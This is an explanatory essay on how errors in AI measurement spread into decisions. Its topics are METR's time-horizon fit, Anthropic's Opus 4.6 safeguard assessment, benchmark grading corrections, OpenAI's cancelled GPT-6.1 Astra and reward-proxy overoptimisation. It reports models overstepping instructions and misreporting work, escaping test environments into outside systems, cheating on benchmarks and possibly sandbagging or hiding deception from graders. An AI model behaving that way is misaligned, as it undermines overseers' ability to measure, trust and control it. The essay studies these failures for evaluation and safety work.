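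The effect on a model depends on where most of its results lie. A fitted curve can't move far from the data, so a penalty that flattens it makes it pivot around the tasks that the model actually attempted. A strong model passes most of those, and its 50% point lies out among the longest tasks, where a flatter curve arrives later. A weak model fails most of them, and its 50% point lies among the short tasks, where flattening moves it to a shorter length. With invented numbers, suppose the curve pivots at two-hour tasks:

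| Success rate on two-hour tasks | Slope | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (strong model) | 0.60 | 12.5 hours | 74 minutes |
| 75% (strong model) | 0.55, flattened | 14.7 hours | 71 minutes |
| 25% (weak model) | 0.60 | 19 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| 25% (weak model) | 0.55, flattened | 16 minutes | 1.3 minutes |

The 80% horizon falls in both cases because it lies to the left of the pivot, where a flatter curve is lower.

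METR's real results moved in the same directions. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from about 14 hours 30 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes, while its 80% horizon rose from 1 hour 3 minutes to about 1 hour 10 minutes. By the formula above, the penalty had flattened Opus 4.6's slope from about 0.59 to 0.53.

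METR kept the penalty in its code but raised the multiplier from 10 to 100,000, which leaves the penalty with no practical effect. METR did not explain in its correction note how the mistake was found. The published confidence intervals could not have revealed it, because METR produces them by refitting the curve to random resamples of the tasks, and every refit used the same penalty. The uncertainty estimate for the Chinchilla scaling law had failed to reveal a fitting error for a similar reason.

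### Larger uncertainties

A mistake of 17% is small compared with the other doubts about Opus 4.6's horizon, which METR examined in the same note.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Remove the penalty | Down 17% |
| Cap task lengths at 8 hours | Down roughly 10–15% |
| Use another reasonable curve | Down by up to 35% |
| Leave out the publicly available tasks | Down 40% |
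| Allow for errors in the task lengths | Down perhaps 30%, possibly anywhere from 0 to 60% |
| Draw a different sample of tasks | Anywhere from about 5 to 66 hours |

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by no more than 10%. But Opus 4.6's horizon drops to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because of the public tasks in machine-learning research. It did much better than Opus 4.5 on four of these. METR suspects that a handful of tasks can move the result this much. Contamination could also explain the drop, though Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.

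The shape of the curve also makes the fit flatter, because a logistic curve treats failures on very easy tasks as almost impossible, and models occasionally do fail them. METR tested this effect by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. Removing the penalty, which also caused shallow slopes, did not fix this problem.

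METR also tried about ten other ways of fitting the results. It tested many of them by leaving out a group of related tasks, fitting the rest and predicting the results on the omitted tasks. A logistic curve with the same slope for all models predicted best, and it gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of a little over 8 hours. Regularisation would therefore have helped if it had pulled the slopes towards their average instead of zero.

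The task lengths are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80% of its estimated lengths are within a factor of four of the true value. When it expanded its set of tasks in January 2026, it had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and only estimates for the rest. Many of the highest estimates are likely to be too high, which would make the strongest models look better than they are.

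Most of these changes lower the figure, so 12 hours may well be too high. But METR ignores the attempts in which people failed a task, and including them would raise models' horizons by 28–47%, according to a reanalysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026).

### Who used the uncorrected figures

METR published the Opus 4.6 result on 20 February 2026, and the higher figure stood for 11 days. A Sky News report carried in Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said the mood in the technology industry had gone "from feverish to panicked". In the same report, Joel Becker of METR said the group was increasingly nervous about its measurements because the range of possible values was so wide.

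METR recorded the change in the log on its results page and listed it in its *Progress Report* (2026) as a modelling error correction. Two weeks after the fix, Thompson (2026) still gave the announced figure of more than 14 hours in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*. By 2 April, Lee (2026) had given the corrected figure of 12 hours in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* and warned that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

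Forecasters rely on the measure more heavily than journalists do. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI reaches that level when an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The reasons for the change included METR's new set of tasks, the results for Opus 4.6 and two other models, and a cut in the forecaster's estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Another forecast, *METR Time Horizons*, used the uncorrected figures to argue that horizons were growing tenfold a year, and gave a median of three years to artificial general intelligence.

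The mistake probably made little difference to either forecast. If the horizon doubles every four months, a 21% overestimate puts a model about five weeks ahead of its true place on the trend. The horizon grew from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, or seven and a half doublings. The inflated figure for Opus 4.6 would have added just over a quarter of a doubling, making growth look about 4% faster. An understated figure for GPT-4 would make growth look somewhat faster still.

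Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, used the corrected number to revise a forecast. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she writes that in January 2026 she expected the best time horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, and that after the Opus 4.6 result she expected more than 100. She gave less weight to the 12-hour figure, which she did not take literally, than to a count that does not depend on the fitted curve: Opus 4.6 had solved at least once 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* similarly treats the early 2026 jump as one piece of evidence among several, and calls the measurement unreliable.

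The chart also reaches governments and company boards. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes it as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science of AI risks. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that chief executives have radically changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments. A plan that makes sense at a time horizon of 14.5 hours would probably also make sense at 12, and no product launch, safeguard or law is publicly known to have depended on the difference.

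An error would matter most in an assessment of risk, and METR tends to prioritize models whose horizons will help people judge the dangers of autonomous AI. The inflated 50% horizon made the strongest models look more capable, which is the safer mistake when judging risk. The 80% horizon was too low, which could lead people to underestimate the danger.

### Whether the measure is too fragile

Critics have argued that the measure uses too little data to support the conclusions people draw from it. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the leading models' horizons lay between one and four hours, and METR's original set had only 14 tasks in that range. Changing the tasks can also move results far more than the penalty did. When METR expanded the task set in January, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since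 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

METR had already conceded much of this in a reply by one of the measure's main authors, who had "no idea" whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours and saw little point in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% better than the last. The author instead defended the long-run trend. The longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest, a range of about 13 doublings, so even an error of a factor of two at one end would change the estimated doubling time by less than a tenth. ErnestScribbler's later reanalysis supports this defence. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, although an error in the times humans take on tasks as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

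The defence is weaker for claims that progress has recently sped up, because these depend on the newest models and the longest tasks. According to METR's reply, a systematic error in the estimated lengths could have misled METR about the acceleration in 2025. The defence is weaker still for forecasts. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to the results and found that they matched about equally well. Steady exponential growth gave average forecasts of September 2028 for a one-month horizon and July 2032 for a 125-year horizon. One kind of accelerating growth gave November 2027 and December 2029.

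In the same reanalysis, the critic claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected the critic had mistaken errors in the estimated task lengths for real differences in difficulty. Two careful analyses disagree by a factor of around 20, which is a good reason not to base a decision on the 80% figure.

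METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while much real work depends on context and other people. A better curve would not answer the objection that the tasks are too tidy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026, argues that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show much shorter horizons and slower growth than extrapolations of METR's chart. METR accepts that models do worse on messier tasks, and it never presented the horizon as a measure of all work, but the horizon is misspecified when people use it as one.

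### The measure in late 2026

The tasks soon became too short to show where the strongest models would begin to fail, since none took a person longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A different problem arose in June, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The result depended heavily on how METR counted attempts that broke the rules, which it detected at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

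On 20 November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and found some capabilities still growing exponentially. Models did worse where the work called for judgment. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

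## Claude Opus 4.6 and the tests behind a release decision

Capability tests inform forecasts, and developers also use them to decide how well they must protect a new model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it followed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards once a model has any of certain dangerous abilities, such as doing an entry-level researcher's whole job. A false fail is the dangerous error in these tests because it makes a capable model look safe.

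### How a false fail weakens the safeguards

Suppose a company adds safeguards to any model that solves at least 50% of a set of tasks. A new model really solves 60%, but the grader rejects a quarter of its correct solutions and accepts no wrong ones. The measured score is

0.60 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.45

The model scores 45%, so the company releases it without the extra safeguards. With this grader, a model has to solve two thirds of the tasks to score 50%, so the company will fail to apply the safeguards to any model whose true success rate is between 50% and 67%.

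A bigger test would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer. With 1,000 tasks, the usual margin of error is about three percentage points, which puts the score between 42% and 48%, apparently well clear of the threshold. A false pass does less harm here, though it may lead the company to add unnecessary safeguards to a harmless model, which is expensive and irritates users.

Anthropic's tests include "rule-out" evaluations, which use tasks easier than the ability the company is worried about. A model that can't finish a day's programming can't replace a programmer, so a low score rules out that ability with little effort, while a high score means only that the company needs to look harder. A false fail is particularly damaging at this stage because it can end the inquiry before anyone has looked at the model closely.

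In tests of behaviour, the dangerous error is instead a false pass, such as a grader marking a deceptive output as honest. An accurate count can also mislead if it counts the wrong thing. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that, according to Anthropic, a model could score well on a refusal test by declining every question about suicide, and so fail people in a crisis.

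### The steps of the decision

Anthropic tested several saved copies of Opus 4.6 from different points in training. It had removed the safety training from some of them so that refusals would not hide what they could do. Its assessment counted the scores of every copy, including the best ones. This protects against one copy scoring unusually low, but a faulty grader lowers the scores of all the copies alike.

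Three teams, covering biology, cyberattacks and autonomous research, wrote a report on their findings, and a separate team wrote a critique of it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, received both documents and made the decision. Anthropic also consulted outside experts on the final results. It released the model with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, having decided that the model did not need those of level 4.

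The tests themselves gave less help with this than the procedure suggests.

| Danger | Test results for Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Exceeded most of the thresholds on short tasks | Below the level 4 threshold, mainly on staff judgement |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Better than Opus 4.5 on biology tasks, slightly less helpful to people in a trial | Below the level 4 threshold, but less clearly than Anthropic would like |
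| Cyberattacks | About 100% on one benchmark with 30 attempts per task, 66% on another with one attempt | The policy sets no formal threshold |

Anthropic wrote in the system card that Opus 4.6 had "roughly reached" the AI research scores below which it could easily rule out the model's ability to fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job at the company. It relied instead on its employees' impressions of how the model handled long, complicated work, and on a survey of 16 of them. None of the 16 believed the model could fully automate such a job.

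Anthropic acknowledged that the call was close. In one automated test, the model performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. Some of the people surveyed thought Opus 4.6 would already cross the threshold with powerful enough scaffolding and tools. A weak scaffold, like a grader that fails correct answers, produces a score below what the model can do.

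A wrong verdict on whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI research threshold would have had limited effect, because Anthropic had already met one of the two requirements that crossing it triggers and had promised to meet the other. The first is ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had. The second is a written case that the company has identified and reduced the risks from a model pursuing harmful goals. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report to that standard for every more capable frontier model, so that it would not have to depend on such a difficult and subjective judgement. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, within days of the launch, and METR (2026) published an outside review of it in March. When a measurement is too close to call, treating the model as if it has crossed the threshold is better than developing a finer test, at least while the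 safeguards are practical.

### A survey with no low answer

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) describes problems with the survey itself. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even if all 16 respondents had chosen it, their average estimate could have been anywhere from zero to almost 50%. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1% or letting respondents enter any percentage.

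Five of the 16 at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that some had been thinking of a different or easier threshold and others had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that the company had pressured them, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. But following up only on the alarming answers biases the result even without any pressure, because an employee who gave a reassuring answer after misreading the question never gets the chance to correct it.

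One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". This was a small bug. The lack of a low answer was a misspecification, because the survey recorded the replies accurately but the question was too coarse for the purpose. The wording may also have influenced people's answers. The survey began with a statement that it was a main input to the decision about ASL-4, and the key table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

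METR also doubted that the threshold was in the right place. AI research could speed up enormously without being fully automated if AI systems did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction of the research. By August, Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research, as its *Risk Report* (2026) shows.

METR said that, based only on the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report, it would probably have disagreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. This is good evidence, but the evidence from public use did not exist when Anthropic had to decide whether to release the model.

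### Opus 4.6 worked on its own tests

In a section of the system card on "evaluation integrity under time pressure", Anthropic disclosed that its staff used Opus 4.6 extensively, through the coding tool Claude Code, to debug the software that was testing it, analyse the results and fix problems. Anthropic warned that a misaligned model could influence the software meant to measure its abilities, and that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

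The company thought the danger was slight in this case because it considers its usual training unlikely to produce a model with coherent, dangerous goals, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is circular to the extent that Opus 4.6 had helped repair the tests used to look for those goals.

The model could do damage without bad intentions. A mistake in a repair could make a grader reject correct answers, which would lower the score on a test of a dangerous ability. A team preparing a launch hopes for a low score on such a test, so it may not check the result again. The card reports no such mistake.

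A model could also fail the dangerous-capability tests on purpose. To check for this, Anthropic had a model read a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from those tests, looking for refusals and deliberate underperformance. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card, objects that such a check relies on the model admitting in its visible reasoning that it is holding back. Anthropic assumes only that a model holding back would probably admit it at least sometimes. That assumption is slightly less safe because of the training error that showed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning to graders.

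Mowshowitz thought it was right to release Opus 4.6 with ASL-3 protections, but he also thought the process was "breaking down" and could not be trusted to give the right answer for a future Opus 5. In the first part of the same commentary, he complained that there was too little time for testing and cited the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who worried that Opus 4.6 and other Claude models had done so much of the evaluation themselves.

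### Small corrections after the launch

Anthropic went on correcting the system card for a month. Most of the changes to scores came from a better program for detecting cheating.

| Test | First published | Corrected | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, one agent | 83.97% | 83.73% | 3 more answers obtained in an unintended way |
| BrowseComp, several agents | 86.81% | 86.57% | 11 more such answers, of which 8 held up when rerun |
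| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 53.1% | 53.0% | 3 more cases of cheating |

BrowseComp tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the web, but some of the test's answers have leaked online. For the multi-agent score, Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 affected questions. For the single-agent score, it marked the three affected answers wrong without a rerun. That may have been too harsh, since the agents still answered most of the 11 correctly once the leaks were blocked.

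These errors were harmless mainly because of their direction and the test they affected, not their size. They were false passes, so the published scores had made the model look slightly too capable, and the card does not list BrowseComp among the tests for the decision about safeguards.

A correction would reveal a harmful mistake if it raised the score on a test that counted toward the release decision. In the invented example, someone repairs the grader a month after the launch, the score rises from 45% to 60%, and the company learns that it should have added safeguards before release. It could still add them or withdraw the model, but it couldn't undo any help the model had already given. Even a quarter-point correction could matter if the score were just under the threshold and the company decided by the score alone.

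### CORE-Bench: from 42% to 95%

Large upward corrections do happen. Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, rose from 42% to 95% within days. Anthropic gives only those two scores, but Sayash Kapoor, who helped build the benchmark, published the steps in between in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025).

| Step | Score | Gain in percentage points |
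|---|---|---|
| Standard scaffold (CORE-Agent), original grading | 42.2% | |
| Claude Code as the scaffold, original grading | 77.8% | 35.6 |
| Claude Code, corrected grading | 95.5% | 17.7 |

About two thirds of the rise came from the new scaffold and one third from the corrected grading. The split might have been different if the team had fixed the grading first, because unfair grading lowers an agent's score only on tasks it solves, and the agent may have solved fewer of the affected tasks with the old scaffold.

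Kapoor's team had run every task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a fourth run should fall. For three runs, the standard formula gives a margin of about five standard deviations on either side of the average. This reasonable method failed when all three runs gave exactly the same number, because the standard deviation was zero and so was the margin. An agent that rounded its answer then failed the task. Other tasks had ambiguous instructions. The team checked Opus 4.5's answers to eight affected tasks, judged all of them correct, and dropped a ninth task because it depended on a data set that was no longer online.

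Here the false fails did keep a score below a real threshold. The team had set aside a second, private set of papers to use once an agent passed 80%. At 77.8%, Opus 4.5 would have fallen just short. Its corrected score passed 80%, which opened the private set. That decision posed no danger, but false fails can keep a score below a safeguard's threshold in the same way.

The effect of the scaffold is harder to guard against, because it differed from model to model. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard gives these results, all with the original grading:

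| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

With the standard scaffold, Opus 4.5 looked weaker than the older Opus 4.1. A company that used this test with a 50% threshold would have flagged Opus 4.1 and cleared Opus 4.5. Kapoor suspects that Anthropic had tuned the newer models to work well with Claude Code, or that detailed instructions which once helped weaker models now hindered the newer ones. A fixed scaffold is fair in that every model faces the same conditions, but a safety test should measure the most a model can do, so developers have to try several scaffolds.

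Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, found the errors, and Kapoor's team spent three days confirming them. Anthropic had an interest in a fair score for its own model. On a test of dangerous abilities, a low score is convenient for the developer, which gives it an incentive not to look for errors that lower the score.

False fails of this kind have also occurred in METR's time-horizon tasks. Anthropic describes several tasks where the instructions were to reach a stated score, but the grader passed only results that exceeded it. The grader therefore failed models that stopped at the target as instructed, and could pass models that ignored the instruction.

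### METR's later reviews

In August 2026 Anthropic published a new risk report. Its argument about misaligned models starts from the claim that such models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, though the report lists as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

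An argument that starts from what models can't do relies heavily on capability tests, and it loses its first support if those tests understate a model's abilities. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

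Jurkovic and colleagues based the October review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They described the review as relatively lightweight and wrote it under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions. For the November review, METR also had extensive private data and had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything.

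In October, before the second review came out, Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed this but doubted that six people could audit a leading laboratory, since they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. A reviewer with so little time can catch a miscounted survey answer, but finding a grader that rejects good solutions requires time to read the graded answers.

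### A release that OpenAI stopped

Tests can also block a launch, as they did in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The article does not name the two evaluations.

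Although Astra overstepped its instructions and misreported its work, NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it was less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task gets hard. The two results may be connected, since a model that has learned to keep going might also keep going when it should stop and ask. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Jain describing a trade-off in anything to do with safety and alignment.

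This was a marked change for OpenAI, which had launched the sycophantic GPT-4o despite its own testers' doubts. Since July, two OpenAI models had escaped their test environment and broken into the developer platform Hugging Face, and another had got into an Australian health database. After these incidents, it was hard to dismiss a bad result on staying within limits as a quirk of the test.

Comparing a model with its predecessor also makes a result less sensitive to a faulty grader. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old model deceives users in 4% of tasks and the new one in 5%, and that the grader catches 70% of the deceptions by either. The measured rates are 2.8% and 3.5%, which are both too low, but the new model still has the higher rate. The comparison fails if the new model has also become better at hiding its deceptions. If the grader catches only half of them, the new model's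 measured rate is 2.5%, and it appears more honest than the old one.

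## How an error in a measure reaches later decisions

A comparison between two models can still be valid when the grader is too faulty to use for training or for deciding whether a model meets a threshold. The harm from an error therefore depends on which decisions use the number as well as how wrong it is. The table compares the eight cases from 2020 to 2026.

| Case | What was wrong | Who relied on it | Decision it fed | How long it lasted | What could be undone |
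|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | Small runs gave too steep a slope | Builders of GPT-3, BLOOM and probably other models | Model size and amount of text | About two years | Plans for later models, but not the computing already spent |
| GPT-4o | User ratings rewarded flattery | OpenAI | Training and launch | Less than a week in general use | The release, but not the conversations |
| Goblins | A style reward favoured creature metaphors | OpenAI | Which answers training reinforced | At least five months | The reward and later training data, but not the habit in GPT-5.5 |
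| Chains of thought | Graders saw the model's reasoning | Anthropic, OpenAI, outside evaluators | Training, and trust in the reasoning as evidence | At least four Anthropic models and two from OpenAI | Graders for later models, but not the finished training |
| Training tasks | Wrong keys, leaked repairs, missing text | Training teams, readers of a 2024 paper | What to reward, which version to keep | From one version to about two years | The leaked score, before anyone built on it |
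| SWE-bench | Tests failed good patches and passed bad ones | Developers and buyers of models | Comparison of models | About 18 months for Verified, five for the advice to use Pro | Scores for which the patches are public |
| Time horizon | A penalty flattened the fitted curves | Forecasters and journalists | Forecasts of AI progress | 11 days for the Opus 4.6 figure | METR's own figures, but not the copies |
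| Opus 4.6 | Tests near their limit, a survey with no low answer | Anthropic | Safeguards at release | About three months, until METR's review | Safeguards, but not any help the model had already given |

The last column depends mostly on whether the number had been used in training. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that METR fits each model's curve separately, so correcting a horizon took only one new fit. A training run mixes the effects of millions of rewards in the same parameters, so the only complete repair for a wrong reward is to retrain the model.

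### Rankings and thresholds

A simple equation separates errors that change a ranking from errors that don't:

measured score = true quality + error

An error that is the same for every model does not affect their ranking, because it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. But the error remains when a score is compared with a fixed threshold. In the invented example below, version A is candid and version B flatters its users.

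| | True quality | Score if the grader takes 4 points from everyone | Score if the grader adds 6 points for flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 62 | 58 | 62 |
| Version B | 58 | 54 | 64 |

With a threshold of 60, A should pass and B should fail. With the constant error, both versions fail, but A still ranks first. With the error that depends on behaviour, both pass and B ranks first, so the ranking and the decision on B are both wrong.

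An error can also distort the gaps between models' scores without changing their order. METR's penalty widened the measured gap between strong and weak models, which had little effect on their ranking but made progress look faster than it was.

A constant error changes a threshold decision only if the true score is close to the threshold. Because models improve from one release to the next, some model will eventually cross it. Suppose a company adds safeguards once a model scores 60, quality rises by 10 points with each release, and the grader scores every model 4 points too low. A model whose true quality is between 60 and 64 will wrongly stay below the threshold. The chance that some release lands in that range is 4 in 10, and if one does, the company adds its safeguards one model too late.

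Random noise can also change the decision. If a model's true score is above the threshold by one standard deviation of the noise, the model still has a 16% chance of scoring below the threshold.

A constant error in the reward does not affect reinforcement learning. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, which removes any error that all the attempts share. In the formula from the GPT-2 example, a constant error multiplies the weight of every answer by the same factor, which cancels because the probabilities must add up to one. An error that depends on the answer remains, and training amplifies it.

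### Choosing the best of several candidates

Choosing the highest score also favours the candidate with the most flattering error. Suppose a team tests ten equally good versions of a model, and the test adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one point. Let Φ(x) be the chance that one version's error is below x. The chance that all ten are below x is Φ(x)¹⁰, and the average of the largest error is

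∫ x · 10 · φ(x) · Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54

where φ is the normal density. The winner therefore looks about 1.5 points better than it is, although no single measurement was biased. With two candidates the excess is 0.56 points, and with a hundred it is 2.5.

The choice doesn't matter here, because every version was equally good. The inflated score does harm only if someone uses it, for example by announcing it as progress or comparing it with a threshold. In a test for dangerous abilities, the same bias errs toward caution. Anthropic counted the best scores among several saved copies of Opus 4.6, so random noise would tend to make the model look more dangerous.

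If the versions really do differ in quality, noise in the test reduces the gain from picking the one with the highest score. Suppose true quality also varies with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring of ten versions then scores 2.18 points above average, but only half of that lead reflects true quality. The team gains 1.09 points of quality, compared with 1.54 if the test were perfect.

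A habit that earns undeserved points is worse than random noise in the scores. If one of ten equally good versions has a habit that adds three points to its score, that version scores highest about 90% of the time. If the habit also lowers the version's true quality by one point and the score doesn't reflect the loss, the team will usually pick the worst of the ten. Reducing the noise makes this even more likely.

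### Training against a proxy

Reinforcement learning can search much further than a team choosing among ten versions. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as the search continues. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They then optimised GPT-3 models against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by keeping the best of *n* answers.

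The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gold reward:

best of *n*: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy (this β is not the strength of the KL penalty). In the first formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000. It then correctly predicted the results for *n* up to 60,000, which is much stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

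Proxies withstood more optimisation when they were larger or had more training data. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The larger of the two model sizes trained against the proxy did not exploit it more. A KL penalty did no better than stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

They also found that KL divergence is a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with choosing the best of many answers, because reinforcement learning produced a much larger divergence for the same gain. A training run with the same KL divergence as choosing the best of 60,000 answers has therefore not necessarily exploited the proxy's errors as thoroughly.

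Random error cannot explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then among answers with a higher proxy score the average gold reward is also higher. It rises by

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

for each extra point of proxy score. This fraction is the half in the example of ten versions that really differ. It can be small but never negative, so noise of this kind slows the improvement and cannot reverse it. The researchers mainly blame answers unlike any the proxy had seen in training. A proxy might learn that longer answers are better, for instance, which is true only up to a point.

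This experiment is now old, and its gold judge was itself a model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how far a developer can push a proxy trained on M comparisons. They proved that the gain in true reward is at most roughly

σ √(2 · min{K, log(pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The square root comes from the same mathematics as the choice among ten versions. The largest of *n* normal draws grows roughly as √(2 log *n*), and taking the best of *n* produces a divergence of about log *n*.

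The smaller of K and log(pM) sets the limit. Once K exceeds log(pM), the data cannot support further gain, and more optimisation only risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the useful K by log 10, or 2.3 nats. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the achievable gain by only about 11% if p is 1. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the square-root-logarithm form explained 97–99% of the variation.

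Both studies assume that the judge who labels the data is right. More comparisons bring the proxy closer to the judge's preferences, but they don't correct for a judge who prefers flattering answers.

A proxy that accurately measures one thing can also do harm by leaving out others. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which true value is happiness *x* plus beauty *y*, neither can be negative, and limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The proxy counts only happiness, so maximising it raises *x* to about 4.25 and reduces *y* to zero. The total falls from 6 to about 4.25 for someone who started with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 for someone who started with 2 of each. Whether the proxy helps or harms therefore depends on the starting point. A reward that improved an early, clumsy model may damage a later one that already balances several goals well.

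### Data written by earlier models

The goblin case suggests that a rewarded habit can pass to the next model through an earlier model's answers. OpenAI also names a second path, the use of such answers as preference data. Reward models learn from preference data, so the habit could also get into the next grader.

The goblins were visible in the text, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also pick up a trait from data with no apparent connection to it. They called this subliminal learning. In their basic experiment, the researchers use a system prompt to tell one model, the teacher, that it loves owls, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They keep only the well-formed numbers and fine-tune a second model, the student, on them. The student then names owls as its favourite animal more often than a control student trained on an ordinary model's numbers.

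The effect varies by model and by preference. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed it in two small open models and extended it to politicians. One Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But students of teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals. A third model, Ministral, showed almost no effect. A statistical classifier could hardly tell the teachers' numbers from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 on a scale where guessing gives 0.50.

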